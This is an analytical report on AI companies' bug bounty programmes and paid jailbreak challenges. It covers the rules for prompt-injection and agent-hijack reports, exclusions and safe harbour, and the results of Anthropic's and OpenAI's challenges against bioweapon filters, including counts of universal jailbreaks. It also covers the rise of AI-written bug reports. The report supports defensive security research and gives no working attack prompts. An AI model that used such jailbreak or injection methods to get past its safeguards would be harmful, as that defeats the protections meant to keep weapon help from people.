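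In October 2025 Google opened a separate programme for its AI products, which it sorts into three tiers. It pays up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for a "rogue action", in which an attacker makes an AI product change a victim's account or data. It reportedly pays no more than $5,000 for model theft.

That payment looks very low for a developer's most valuable asset. One possible explanation is that the AI programme covers theft through a product's ordinary interface, while a break-in to the servers that hold the weights would come under Google's main programme, which pays up to $101,010 for flaws in the most sensitive systems. The two payments would then reflect how much of the model each attack is likely to reveal.

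Under the March 2025 rules, Google accepted model theft attacks that extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model and excluded those that recovered them imprecisely. Google can easily confirm an exact match, while a dispute over an approximate copy could last a long time. But many thieves would be content with an approximate copy. A competitor can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a method called distillation, without learning the original weights.

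### The Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI's second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026 for problems that pose a real risk but don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers much of what Google calls abuse. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the problem must lie in the design or implementation of an active product, an attacker must be able to use it to cause material harm, and OpenAI must be able to address it through a clear set of steps. Researchers must use their own test accounts as the victims.

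Most of the programme concerns agents. OpenAI pays for reports showing that planted text can reliably make someone's agent leak sensitive information or take a harmful action, or that one of OpenAI's agents can perform a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. The scope includes connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which DIGIT describes as a way for agents to connect to systems such as email, databases and file storage. These connections increase what an attacker can do after hijacking a user's agent.

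OpenAI also pays for reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a competitor could train a model on those steps. The third category is evasion of account controls, such as bans and checks against automated use. These controls are part of a developer's defence against attackers who use capable models, because banning an attacker achieves little if they can open another account the same day.

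SecurityWeek reports that the highest reward is $7,500, for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues with recommended fixes. An injection that makes an agent hand over a user's email could therefore earn much less than a one-click account takeover, though the two might do the victim similar harm. OpenAI may consider the injection less valuable to learn about, since engineers can fix the cause of the takeover but can only make the injection less likely to work. The boundary between the programmes is also uncertain. OpenAI transfers reports between the two depending on scope, and it asks researchers to submit any access beyond a user's permissions to the security bounty. Under the November 2026 rewards, the choice of programme could change the reward for a single report by tens of thousands of dollars.

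### Why a reproduction threshold is needed

OpenAI pays for a hijack only if it works at least half the time, because the same planted text may hijack a model on one attempt and fail on the next. If a piece of text hijacks an agent 1% of the time, a researcher who tries it 200 times has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) and can send OpenAI a recording of it. The recording would be real, but OpenAI could learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous the text was.

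OpenAI's staff therefore have to repeat the attack, and the result depends on how many times they try, which OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify. Suppose they make ten attempts and require five successes. Text that works 20% of the time would pass only about 3% of the time, so the test would exclude most weak attacks. But text that works exactly half the time would fail in 38% of cases. A researcher whose attack is close to the threshold has good reason to improve it before reporting it, or to include a full record of trials.

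The threshold helps with triage but is a poor guide to danger, which depends on both the success rate and the number of attempts. If 100,000 agents read a page with planted text that works 1% of the time, the attacker can expect 1,000 victims. An attacker who can send the same person's agent 100 messages, each with a 2% chance of success, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Agents make it easy to try many times, because they read large numbers of pages and messages without anyone watching each one.

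OpenAI could take this into account by multiplying the measured success rate by the number of users the text could plausibly reach, and paying a smaller reward when the rate is below 50%. Google's old grid had a similar probability rating, but it measured practical obstacles to an attack, such as needing access to the victim's device, and not the randomness of a model. A lower threshold would take more of OpenAI's staff time, since confirming a 1% success rate takes hundreds of trials.

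### What the programmes exclude

Attackers can ignore these exclusions. Most of the exclusions have good reasons, so the risk they leave depends mainly on whether the developer protects the excluded areas in some other way.

Social engineering means deceiving people to gain access, for example with a fake login page. Anthropic excludes it from its bug bounty and forbids researchers from trying it on employees or contractors. The employees haven't agreed to take part, and if thousands of strangers sent fake messages, staff would find it harder to notice a real attack. A hired red team can test the same weakness within agreed limits. Such testing is probably becoming more important, since a capable model can write a convincing message to each employee at little cost.

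Anthropic also excludes compromises that involve an insider. If it paid for them, an employee could plant a flaw, have a friend report it and share the reward. The developer has to manage insider risk through background checks, limits on each person's access, and monitoring. Physical intrusion also needs to be handled outside the bounty, because a stranger who breaks into a building to test its alarms could get hurt, and guards can't tell them from a burglar.

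In dependency hijacking, an attacker takes over an outside software package that a developer uses, or publishes a malicious one under a name that the developer's systems will fetch. Proving that this works can mean releasing a package to the public, and it may then run on the computers of people who never agreed to a test. That risk justifies a ban on live demonstrations, but a developer can choose which packages its systems may fetch, and it should want to hear about a careless setting. Anthropic's exclusion covers all dependency hijacking, though the company reserves discretion over its exclusions and could pay for a report that proved the bad setting without publishing anything.

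Third-party services pose a different problem because a developer can't authorise tests on systems it doesn't own. OpenAI requires anyone who tests MCP connections to follow the terms of service of the other companies involved. If a connected email provider forbids security testing, a researcher may be unable to examine the whole path from a malicious message to the agent's response, even though an attacker can use all of it. The researcher could build an imitation of the provider's service, but it might not have the same flaws.

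Anthropic also excludes denial of service (overloading a system until other people can't use it) and forbids tools that generate a lot of traffic. These rules are meant to protect paying customers, but the traffic rule limits how freely researchers can point AI agents at the live service. Attackers' only reason to limit traffic is that it draws attention, and they can spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic asks participants to register with a HackerOne email address and mark each request with their HackerOne name, to help tell researchers from attackers. The mark helps Anthropic contact a researcher whose test is causing trouble, but it's weak evidence of good intentions because an attacker could add one too.

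Several exclusions cover minor web flaws, such as a missing HttpOnly flag, the setting that stops scripts on a page from reading a login cookie. Scanners report such flaws in large numbers, and most do no harm on their own, but attackers can combine them. A missing HttpOnly flag becomes serious once a second flaw lets the attacker run a script on the page. Anthropic allows for this by accepting several flaws in one report when the researcher needs all of them to show the impact. As models get better at finding such combinations, developers may have to reconsider how many minor flaws they can safely leave unfixed.

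Anthropic's list of exclusions also includes "account takeovers", which it says covers brute-force attacks (guessing passwords in bulk) on other people's accounts. Anthropic may only intend to stop researchers from attacking real users, which another of its rules already forbids. But the literal wording also excludes the kind of flaw that OpenAI uses to advertise a $51,577 reward. A researcher who finds such a flaw in Claude would be wise to ask Anthropic before working on it further.

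When a supplier patches a newly published flaw in widely used software, every customer needs time to install the patch, and a developer doesn't want to pay dozens of people to report a flaw it already knows about. Anthropic excludes widely publicised zero-days until a patch has been available for 30 days. Elsewhere in the same rules, it decides case by case on public zero-days with patches less than seven days old. It doesn't explain how these two periods fit together. Attackers often study a new patch to work out what it fixes, so the exclusion covers some of the days when a flaw is most dangerous. During that time, the developer depends on its own staff to find and patch every affected machine.

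Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes, though Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address. Google and OpenAI also reject reports that only show a model giving information that is easy to find elsewhere. Attackers do use jailbreaks, and OpenAI's private bounties cover some of the most dangerous ones. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden biological questions, from $25,000 to $50,000.

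OpenAI's early Bugcrowd rules contain another exclusion specific to AI products. ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox, and some researchers mistook this feature for a break-in. Others got the model to imitate a computer running their commands. OpenAI asked anyone who claimed to have escaped the sandbox to include the output of a command that identifies the operating system. It also published the output a user would see inside the sandbox, so researchers could check for a false alarm before reporting it.

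### Who may take part

Some rules exclude certain researchers. Anthropic does not accept anyone who lives in a country under United States sanctions or appears on a sanctions list. Google's March 2025 rules excluded people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and the occupied Ukrainian regions of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk. Google also said it no longer paid people in Russia because of administrative difficulties.

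The companies have little choice about sanctions, but the effect is bad for security because a skilled person in a sanctioned place can't earn anything by reporting a flaw to these developers, while a criminal group or a state agency may pay for it.

### What safe harbour covers

A promise not to sue is most useful if researchers can tell in advance whether it applies. OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules are fairly clear on this, stating that researchers "are authorized to perform testing in compliance with this policy". Authorisation matters because computer crime laws, including the main American one, generally forbid access without it. Written permission should therefore give a researcher a better defence against prosecution as well as against a lawsuit from OpenAI.

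Anthropic makes its promise subject to its own legal obligations and requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. The second condition could remove protection when researchers need it most, which is when the legality of their work is in doubt. However, if Anthropic changes its policy, flaws that researchers have already disclosed remain under the old version, so it can't withdraw its promises after receiving a report.

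No developer can make these promises on behalf of others, so a user whose messages a researcher saw by accident might still complain, as might the owner of a connected service. Both developers try to reduce this risk by telling researchers to stop as soon as they see someone else's data and to report what they saw. OpenAI also tells them to delete all copies, while Anthropic tells them not to keep any data.

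Safe harbour is less certain for research on the models themselves. OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules extended it to research on jailbreaks and other model issues, although OpenAI didn't pay for that research through the bounty. The rules also allowed rewards, "in some very limited cases", for academic research on subjects such as the disclosure of model weights. Anthropic invites reports of jailbreaks, but it promises safe harbour for research into "vulnerabilities" under a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope, so a researcher couldn't be sure that the promise covered jailbreak research. Neither company's rules promise to leave a researcher's account open, and an automated filter may be unable to distinguish someone testing a model's refusals from someone who wants the forbidden answer.

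HackerOne has proposed standard terms to remove this kind of doubt. They extend its general safe harbour to good-faith research on AI systems, including tests of a model's behaviour that don't involve a conventional security flaw. In the record of Anthropic's policy from May 2026, HackerOne's fields for the general safe harbour and the AI terms were both empty. Anthropic had not necessarily rejected them, but researchers could rely only on Anthropic's own wording.

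*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues more broadly that reporting flaws in AI systems is far less developed than reporting flaws in software. It calls on developers to accept reports of a wide range of AI flaws and give legal protection to the people who report them. A developer might object that these protections would also cover people who are trying to misuse a model. Requiring researchers to report promptly, register their identity and limit what they keep would partly address this, because someone seeking a dangerous answer for their own use has no reason to report how they got it. But developers would still have trouble with someone who reports one jailbreak and keeps another secret.

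Longpre and colleagues also want a better system for passing reports to everyone who may be affected, since one jailbreak or injection can work on several companies' models. Secrecy terms in bounty rules complicate this. Anthropic tells researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to a third party until it agrees in writing, and its own rules set no deadline for agreeing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. A researcher who finds an injection that works on both Claude and ChatGPT can therefore report it to both companies, but each will handle it under its own rules, and neither has promised to warn a third developer whose product has the same weakness.

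## Paid jailbreak challenges as tests of safeguards

In 2023 OpenAI's bug bounty paid for almost none of the things researchers could get ChatGPT to say. TechTarget quoted a rule that put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a directly verifiable effect on the security of a service. Researchers could report such findings through a separate form. According to TechRadar, OpenAI handled them separately because investigating them takes specialists a great deal of research. By September 2025 the company was offering $25,000 for a single jailbreak of GPT-5, and in July 2026 it made the offer a permanent private programme.

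OpenAI keeps jailbreaks out of its public programmes, having objected in 2023 that they aren't discrete bugs it can fix, but it pays for them in private challenges, including past ones on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In such a challenge, the developer writes a fixed list of questions that its model should refuse, decides how complete an answer must be to count, and admits people it has vetted. The main prize goes to whoever finds one method that gets answers to the whole list. Because the questions and the standard are set in advance, staff don't have to argue over whether an output counts as harm. The developer benefits even if it doesn't fix the winning prompt, because it learns how much work it took to defeat the safeguards and can use the attempts to design better ones.

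Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* set out this approach in August 2024. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A trick that works on one question is of little use to that person, but a universal jailbreak in effect gives them a model with no safeguards.

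In a report written in the first half of 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities proposed two formats: open contests with a panel of judges, and private invitations for trusted people to test internal systems. The forum version, *AI safety bounties*, estimated that a trial would cost $50,000 to $500,000 per programme and predicted that safety bounties would help AI safety less than bug bounties had helped cybersecurity. Developers have mostly chosen private invitations.

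| Challenge | Questions | Top reward | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filters, 2024 | Ten, on weapons of mass destruction | $15,000 | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demonstration, February 2025 | Eight, on chemical weapons | $20,000 | 339 people counted, about 3,700 hours | Four people cleared all eight, one with a universal jailbreak |
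| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, May 2025 | On weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, standing programme, terms of March 2026 | A fixed biological set | $35,000 | No total | No total |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Ten, biological and chemical | $25,000 | None | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April to July 2026 | Five, biological | $25,000, later $50,000 | None | None |
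| OpenAI, standing programme, GPT-5.6 onward | A preset biological challenge | $50,000 | None | None |

### Anthropic's first two tests

The 2024 challenge tested a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models that screen what a user sends and what Claude writes back. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people, and counted 183 as active because they had made at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times.

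Sharma and colleagues used answers from a model without safeguards to make a grading checklist for each question. A participant's answer passed if it earned at least half the points of an average unguarded answer. For most of the programme, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try again. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and only nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model, no single report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

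The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 and may be too high, because it relies partly on participants' own reports of their time. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including rewards for partial results and almost $3,000 for answering surveys. That comes to about $20 an hour, which is cheap for this kind of work.

But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test, so a result like this means little without the rate of wrongful refusals. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also found that the highest-scoring participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters. For example, an answer could score well because it was long, even if it was of little use to anyone building a weapon. The choice of questions also mattered a lot. Only four reports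 contained a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic prompts, jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the filters. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak Claude with what was apparently this version in place. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days into the demonstration, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

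The 3,700-hour total covers only the 339 people who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the demonstration. Including people who typed a few prompts out of curiosity would make the filters look stronger than they were, so Anthropic was right to report the smaller number first.

The public's success can't be compared directly with the vetted participants' failure, because the filters and questions were different and the public got immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was good enough. The tests do show that the earlier result didn't carry over to a system people could actually use. The automated test hadn't predicted the outcome either, since a 4.4% success rate averaged over known types of attack is weak evidence of whether a determined person can find a new one.

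### The standing programme and the successor system

Anthropic (2025) ran the next challenge, on filters it had not yet released, until 18 May. Four days later it moved the participants to a continuing programme on its new Claude Opus 4 model. The March 2026 terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) let accepted participants report at any time and give them free access to a copy of the latest model with its live filters. The programme is also meant to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks.

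*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results from this period comparing four sets of filters. It classes an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions, using the same half-detail pass mark as before.

| Filters | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by participants | Attempts per high-risk vulnerability |
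|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 53,000 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 113,000 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 114,000 |
| Production system, which also reads the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 198,000 |

The separate filters guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the May 2025 challenge, so the top row probably includes that challenge's results, though Cunningham and colleagues don't name it. The four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the people who found them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, evidently the one from the public demonstration. That summary alone would make the older filters look better than they were.

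These findings partly answer OpenAI's 2023 objection. Engineers could not patch the reported jailbreaks one at a time, but they saw that many depended on the filters reading inputs and outputs separately, so they combined the filters. The combined filter cost 50% more to run. Later changes cut the production system's added cost to about 1% of the cost of running the model, and the system refused 0.05% of traffic.

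It is less certain that the production system is the hardest to break. If it were no better than the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would produce no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. This rough calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't, because one person tries many variations of the same idea. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and shifted rewards towards universal attacks before testing the last two systems. The trend across the table is encouraging, but the final row contains too few events to support a strong conclusion on its own.

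A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable, so an attacker who gets past the filters may receive poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two kinds of attack, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the loss varied so much that someone could probably find an attack with a smaller one.

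### OpenAI's challenges

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got all ten questions answered, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. It offered a further $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. The second prize covered a real threat, because an attacker doesn't need a single prompt that works on every question. Testing began on 16 September 2025.

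OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the list from ten questions to five, and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex. A shorter list should be easier to complete. If a method works on each question 80% of the time, independently, it succeeds on all ten questions 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. But the questions may have become harder, and OpenAI doesn't publish them or say how detailed an answer has to be.

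In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6, and stopped accepting GPT-5.5 findings after 27 July. OpenAI has not said in its notices how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won, and no result appears to be public. The increase is weak evidence that the GPT-5.5 prize was still unclaimed in July, since the original offer was only for the first universal jailbreak. OpenAI could equally have paid a winner and decided that it wanted more jailbreaks.

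### What an unclaimed prize can show

An unclaimed prize is informative only if people tried to win it. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in N hours is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So if N hours pass without a find, rates above 3/N are unlikely. For the production system, with an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, that limit is about one universal jailbreak every 580 hours. For the 2024 prototype, it is about one every 1,600 hours, or one every 1,100 at the low end of the estimated testing time.

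That bound is useful for judging the risk from an amateur, but much less so for a criminal group in RAND's OC3 category, which has ten experienced professionals for several months. In three months of 40-hour weeks, they could put in 5,200 hours, more than the estimated total for either test. At the limit of one find per 580 hours, they could expect about nine finds. The true rate may be far lower, and the filters might hold for years, but 1,736 hours without a find are too few to establish that.

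The calculation also assumes that everyone's hours are equally productive. Cunningham and colleagues report direct evidence against this in a footnote. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filters in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty found several, with "substantial effort and automated tools". This is the best available evidence on how to interpret an unclaimed prize, and it suggests doing so cautiously.

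Automation also makes attempts a better measure than hours. The limit for the production system is one universal jailbreak per 66,000 attempts. Participants averaged about 114 attempts an hour, but a program sending one per second would make 66,000 in about 18 hours if nobody stopped it. A program's attempts may be less inventive than a person's, though some participants in the 2024 challenge already used other language models to develop their attacks.

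Anthropic can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that participants had help a real attacker would lack, including a grader, free access and, in the 2024 test, a description of the system's design. Without a grader, a would-be weapon maker can check an answer only by trying to follow it. In the public demonstration, Anthropic also left the filters unchanged so that people could keep probing them. On its normal service, it can update the filters when it sees a new attack and investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off. These advantages are substantial, but they depend on monitoring that the challenges tested only in part. They also matter less against an attacker with relevant expertise, and not at all against one who has stolen the model weights and runs the model without filters.

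The size of the prize limits how long people will search for a jailbreak. A professional who values an hour at $100 would spend at most 500 hours on a $50,000 reward, even if certain to win. If the jailbreak takes 5,000 hours to find, such people will stop looking or never start, and the prize will stay unclaimed whether or not a well-funded attacker could succeed. Without a record of hours spent, an unclaimed $50,000 prize shows roughly that nobody eligible expected to win it quickly enough to be worth the effort. Someone may also have found a jailbreak and kept it to themselves. Sharma and colleagues add that their participants were paid as soon as they got answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

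Finally, a challenge tests filters that are switched on and working. In the 2024 challenge, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that a programming error was letting through some text after the filter had flagged it. An attacker would still have got the answer. A larger gap came to light in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million chats with contractors, which no amount of time spent attacking the filters would have revealed.

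### Cyber jailbreaks and the problem of a pass mark

A fixed list of forbidden questions works fairly well for biological weapons, because few users have a good reason to ask them. In computer security, defenders and attackers ask for much the same help, so it is harder to define a jailbreak.

This became a public dispute in June 2026, when the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug bounties, told the press that she was the only outside expert who had read the report. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she denied that it described a jailbreak. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work. She and more than a hundred other security specialists asked the government to reverse the restrictions.

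After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic published a draft framework for grading cyber jailbreaks and opened a HackerOne programme for reports about Fable 5. The framework grades a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how widely it does so, how easily an attacker could turn it into a tool, and how easily others could discover it (Quartz, 2026). A jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available, or makes a harmful task materially cheaper, quicker or easier for less skilled people (IT Brief New Zealand).

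This is a better standard than counting answers to banned prompts. Chema Alonso, in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), welcomes it partly because many papers on jailbreaks only count such answers. But the standard changes over time, because help with finding a particular flaw may be dangerous in one month and trivial a few months later, once ordinary scanners detect it. Two cyber jailbreaks reported a year apart may therefore get different grades for the same behaviour, and a fall in the number of severe reports could mean either that safeguards had improved or that attackers could now get the same help from other tools.

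### Secrecy and invitations

Anthropic says it limits its challenges to invited people so that staff can answer submissions quickly. It chose the 2024 participants for their available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". These are sensible criteria for deciding who should see the questions, but they make the participants less like the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Fewer than half of those invited became active. The public demonstration drew on a much wider range of people and produced a universal jailbreak within a week.

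Participants in Anthropic's standing programme sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal the questions, details of the filters, or any jailbreak they found, even one that Anthropic has resolved. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

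The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, because a small variation on a published jailbreak may still work after the developer has responded to it. A reader could also learn from the challenge questions which steps in making a weapon are hardest.

Outsiders have to trust the developer, which selects the participants, writes the questions, grades the answers and chooses what to release. They can't check whether the questions resemble what an attacker would ask, or whether an answer that narrowly failed should have passed. Anthropic's ordinary bounty lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies, but a challenge participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model would need Anthropic's consent to tell that competitor.

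None of the arguments for secrecy applies to totals. Sharma and colleagues published the numbers of participants, hours, reports and passes, along with the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues published the numbers of attempts and finds. Both did so without giving attackers a method that works. OpenAI could publish the same kind of totals for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Researchers who want to publish their work may prefer to avoid these programmes, which leaves them dependent on the developer's ordinary channels. Anthropic has an email address for jailbreaks and also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who, with collaborators from a well-known American software security institute, had described several ways around Claude's safeguards in July. The researcher says that Anthropic didn't reply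 and that a jailbreak still worked in December. This is one person's account, and Anthropic may have read the email without replying. Still, a researcher who gets no reply has signed no agreement and is free to publish the method.

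## Programme records: reports received, rewards paid and the effect of AI-written reports

OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions to its ordinary security bounty by March 2025, according to eWeek, and 409 by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is about nine rewards a month in the first two years and 17 a month in the third. OpenAI hasn't published totals for its jailbreak challenges.

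The increase has several possible causes. OpenAI raised its top reward at the start of the third year, and it kept adding products, which gave researchers more to search. AI tools may also have helped them. The totals don't show how much each of these contributed. They also don't show how many reports OpenAI's staff had to read, because they cover only the reports it paid for.

### What each total counts

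For comparison, the table includes the bounty run by curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over networks. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published fuller records of its bounty than any AI developer has of its own.

| Programme and period | What the count covers | Money paid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, April 2023 to March 2025 | 209 rewarded submissions | No total | 9 rewards a month |
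| OpenAI security bounty, March 2025 to March 2026 | 200 more rewards | No total | 17 rewards a month |
| Anthropic bounty, 90 days to May 2026 | 429 reports | $199,450 | $465 per report |
| Google, flaws in AI products, to October 2025 | No count | Over $430,000 | Unknown |
| curl bounty, April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 reports received, 69 flaws rewarded | $84,260 | $177 per report, $1,221 per reward |

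Anthropic's $465 average appears to include reports that earned nothing, so it is a poor guide to what a successful researcher earns. If one in seven reports to Anthropic earned a reward, as at curl, the average for rewarded reports would be about $3,200.

According to Anthropic's HackerOne page in May 2026, the company had paid a total of $550,835. It paid more than a third of that in the latest 90 days, most of which fell before the programme opened to the public. The page also listed 0.81% of reports as critical. This can't be a share of the 429 reports, because three critical reports would make 0.70% and four would make 0.93%. The percentage probably covers a longer period, so multiplying it by 429 would not give the number of critical reports.

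Google's total comes from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, which doesn't say how many reports earned the money. Google had been paying for AI flaws since 2023. SecurityWeek reports that Google paid $12 million across all its bounty programmes in 2024 alone, so AI flaws accounted for only a few per cent of the money. The total may be low because Google's AI products have few serious flaws, but it is also low because Google excludes jailbreaks and most prompt injections that harm nobody else.

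### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

curl's bug bounty received 477 reports in its first five and a half years. Of these, 73 (15%) described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described neither. At the time, the bad reports did little damage because the security team could usually dismiss one in minutes, but Stenberg warned that a long and convincing report, whether written by a person or an AI, could take much longer to disprove.

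By July 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, classed about 20% of the year's submissions as "AI slop", and only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours. Some members had only three hours a week for curl. With one valid report in 20, the team spent at least 30 hours on reports for each real vulnerability (20 reports × 3 people × half an hour). At the earlier rate of 15%, it would have spent about ten.

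The obvious slop doesn't account for the whole fall. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled the people who sent many other bad reports, but he suggested a second explanation, that researchers had already found the easy flaws. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg doesn't know why curl attracted more bad reports than they did.

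He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. He hoped that removing the money would give people less reason to submit invented flaws.

### Many valid reports, without a reward

At first the number of reports fell substantially. curl had moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, so some people may not have found the new address. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and the number of reports rose again.

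| Date | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Under 2 a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | "A small fraction" |
| April 2026 | One every 20 hours | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | No figure |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day for several days | No figure |

The September figure comes from Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and the April figures come from his weekly letter of 18 April 2026 and his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Multiplying reports by the confirmed share gives roughly one vulnerability every ten weeks in early 2025 and more than one a week in April 2026. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in the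 preceding months, and he judged from their language and length that people had used AI for every one.

The end of the bounty may explain this improvement, but so may better AI models. Other programmes offer some evidence on which mattered more. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's programmes, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or of low quality. In April the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports". Programmes that paid were still getting bad reports when curl, which had stopped paying, was getting good ones, which supports Stenberg's view that the money attracted the bad reports.

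On the other hand, when Stenberg asked other open-source maintainers in April whether they saw the same rise in good reports, people from more than 25 projects said yes, including Firefox, which has long paid bounties. His poll was informal, and maintainers who had seen no rise had little reason to answer. Most likely, better models helped people who were already trying to find real flaws, while the chance of a reward kept attracting others who would submit reports regardless of quality. A paying programme may therefore get both good and bad reports at once.

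Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) offers a rare measurement of how quickly researchers adopted these tools. Wordfence pays for reports of flaws in WordPress software and asks researchers whether they used AI. The share who said yes rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in April 2026. Such figures depend on honest answers. Stenberg said in a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN that when curl introduced a similar question, reporters admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it.

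Valid reports can overwhelm a programme too. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund backed by software companies, had paid curl's rewards for years but stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, it had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% of it to people who found flaws and 20% for fixing them. HackerOne, which runs the fund, said AI was speeding up discovery and the balance between finding and fixing had to change. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) adds that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March, but doesn't say which programmes this affected.

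curl's experience might suggest that AI developers could stop paying and still receive good reports. That seems unlikely. Anyone can download curl's source code and point a model at it for as long as they like, while a researcher looking for flaws in Claude or ChatGPT mostly has to probe a live service under rules that limit traffic. Finders of curl flaws also get public credit in the form of a CVE number, which developers seldom assign to flaws on their own servers.

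### Automated finders

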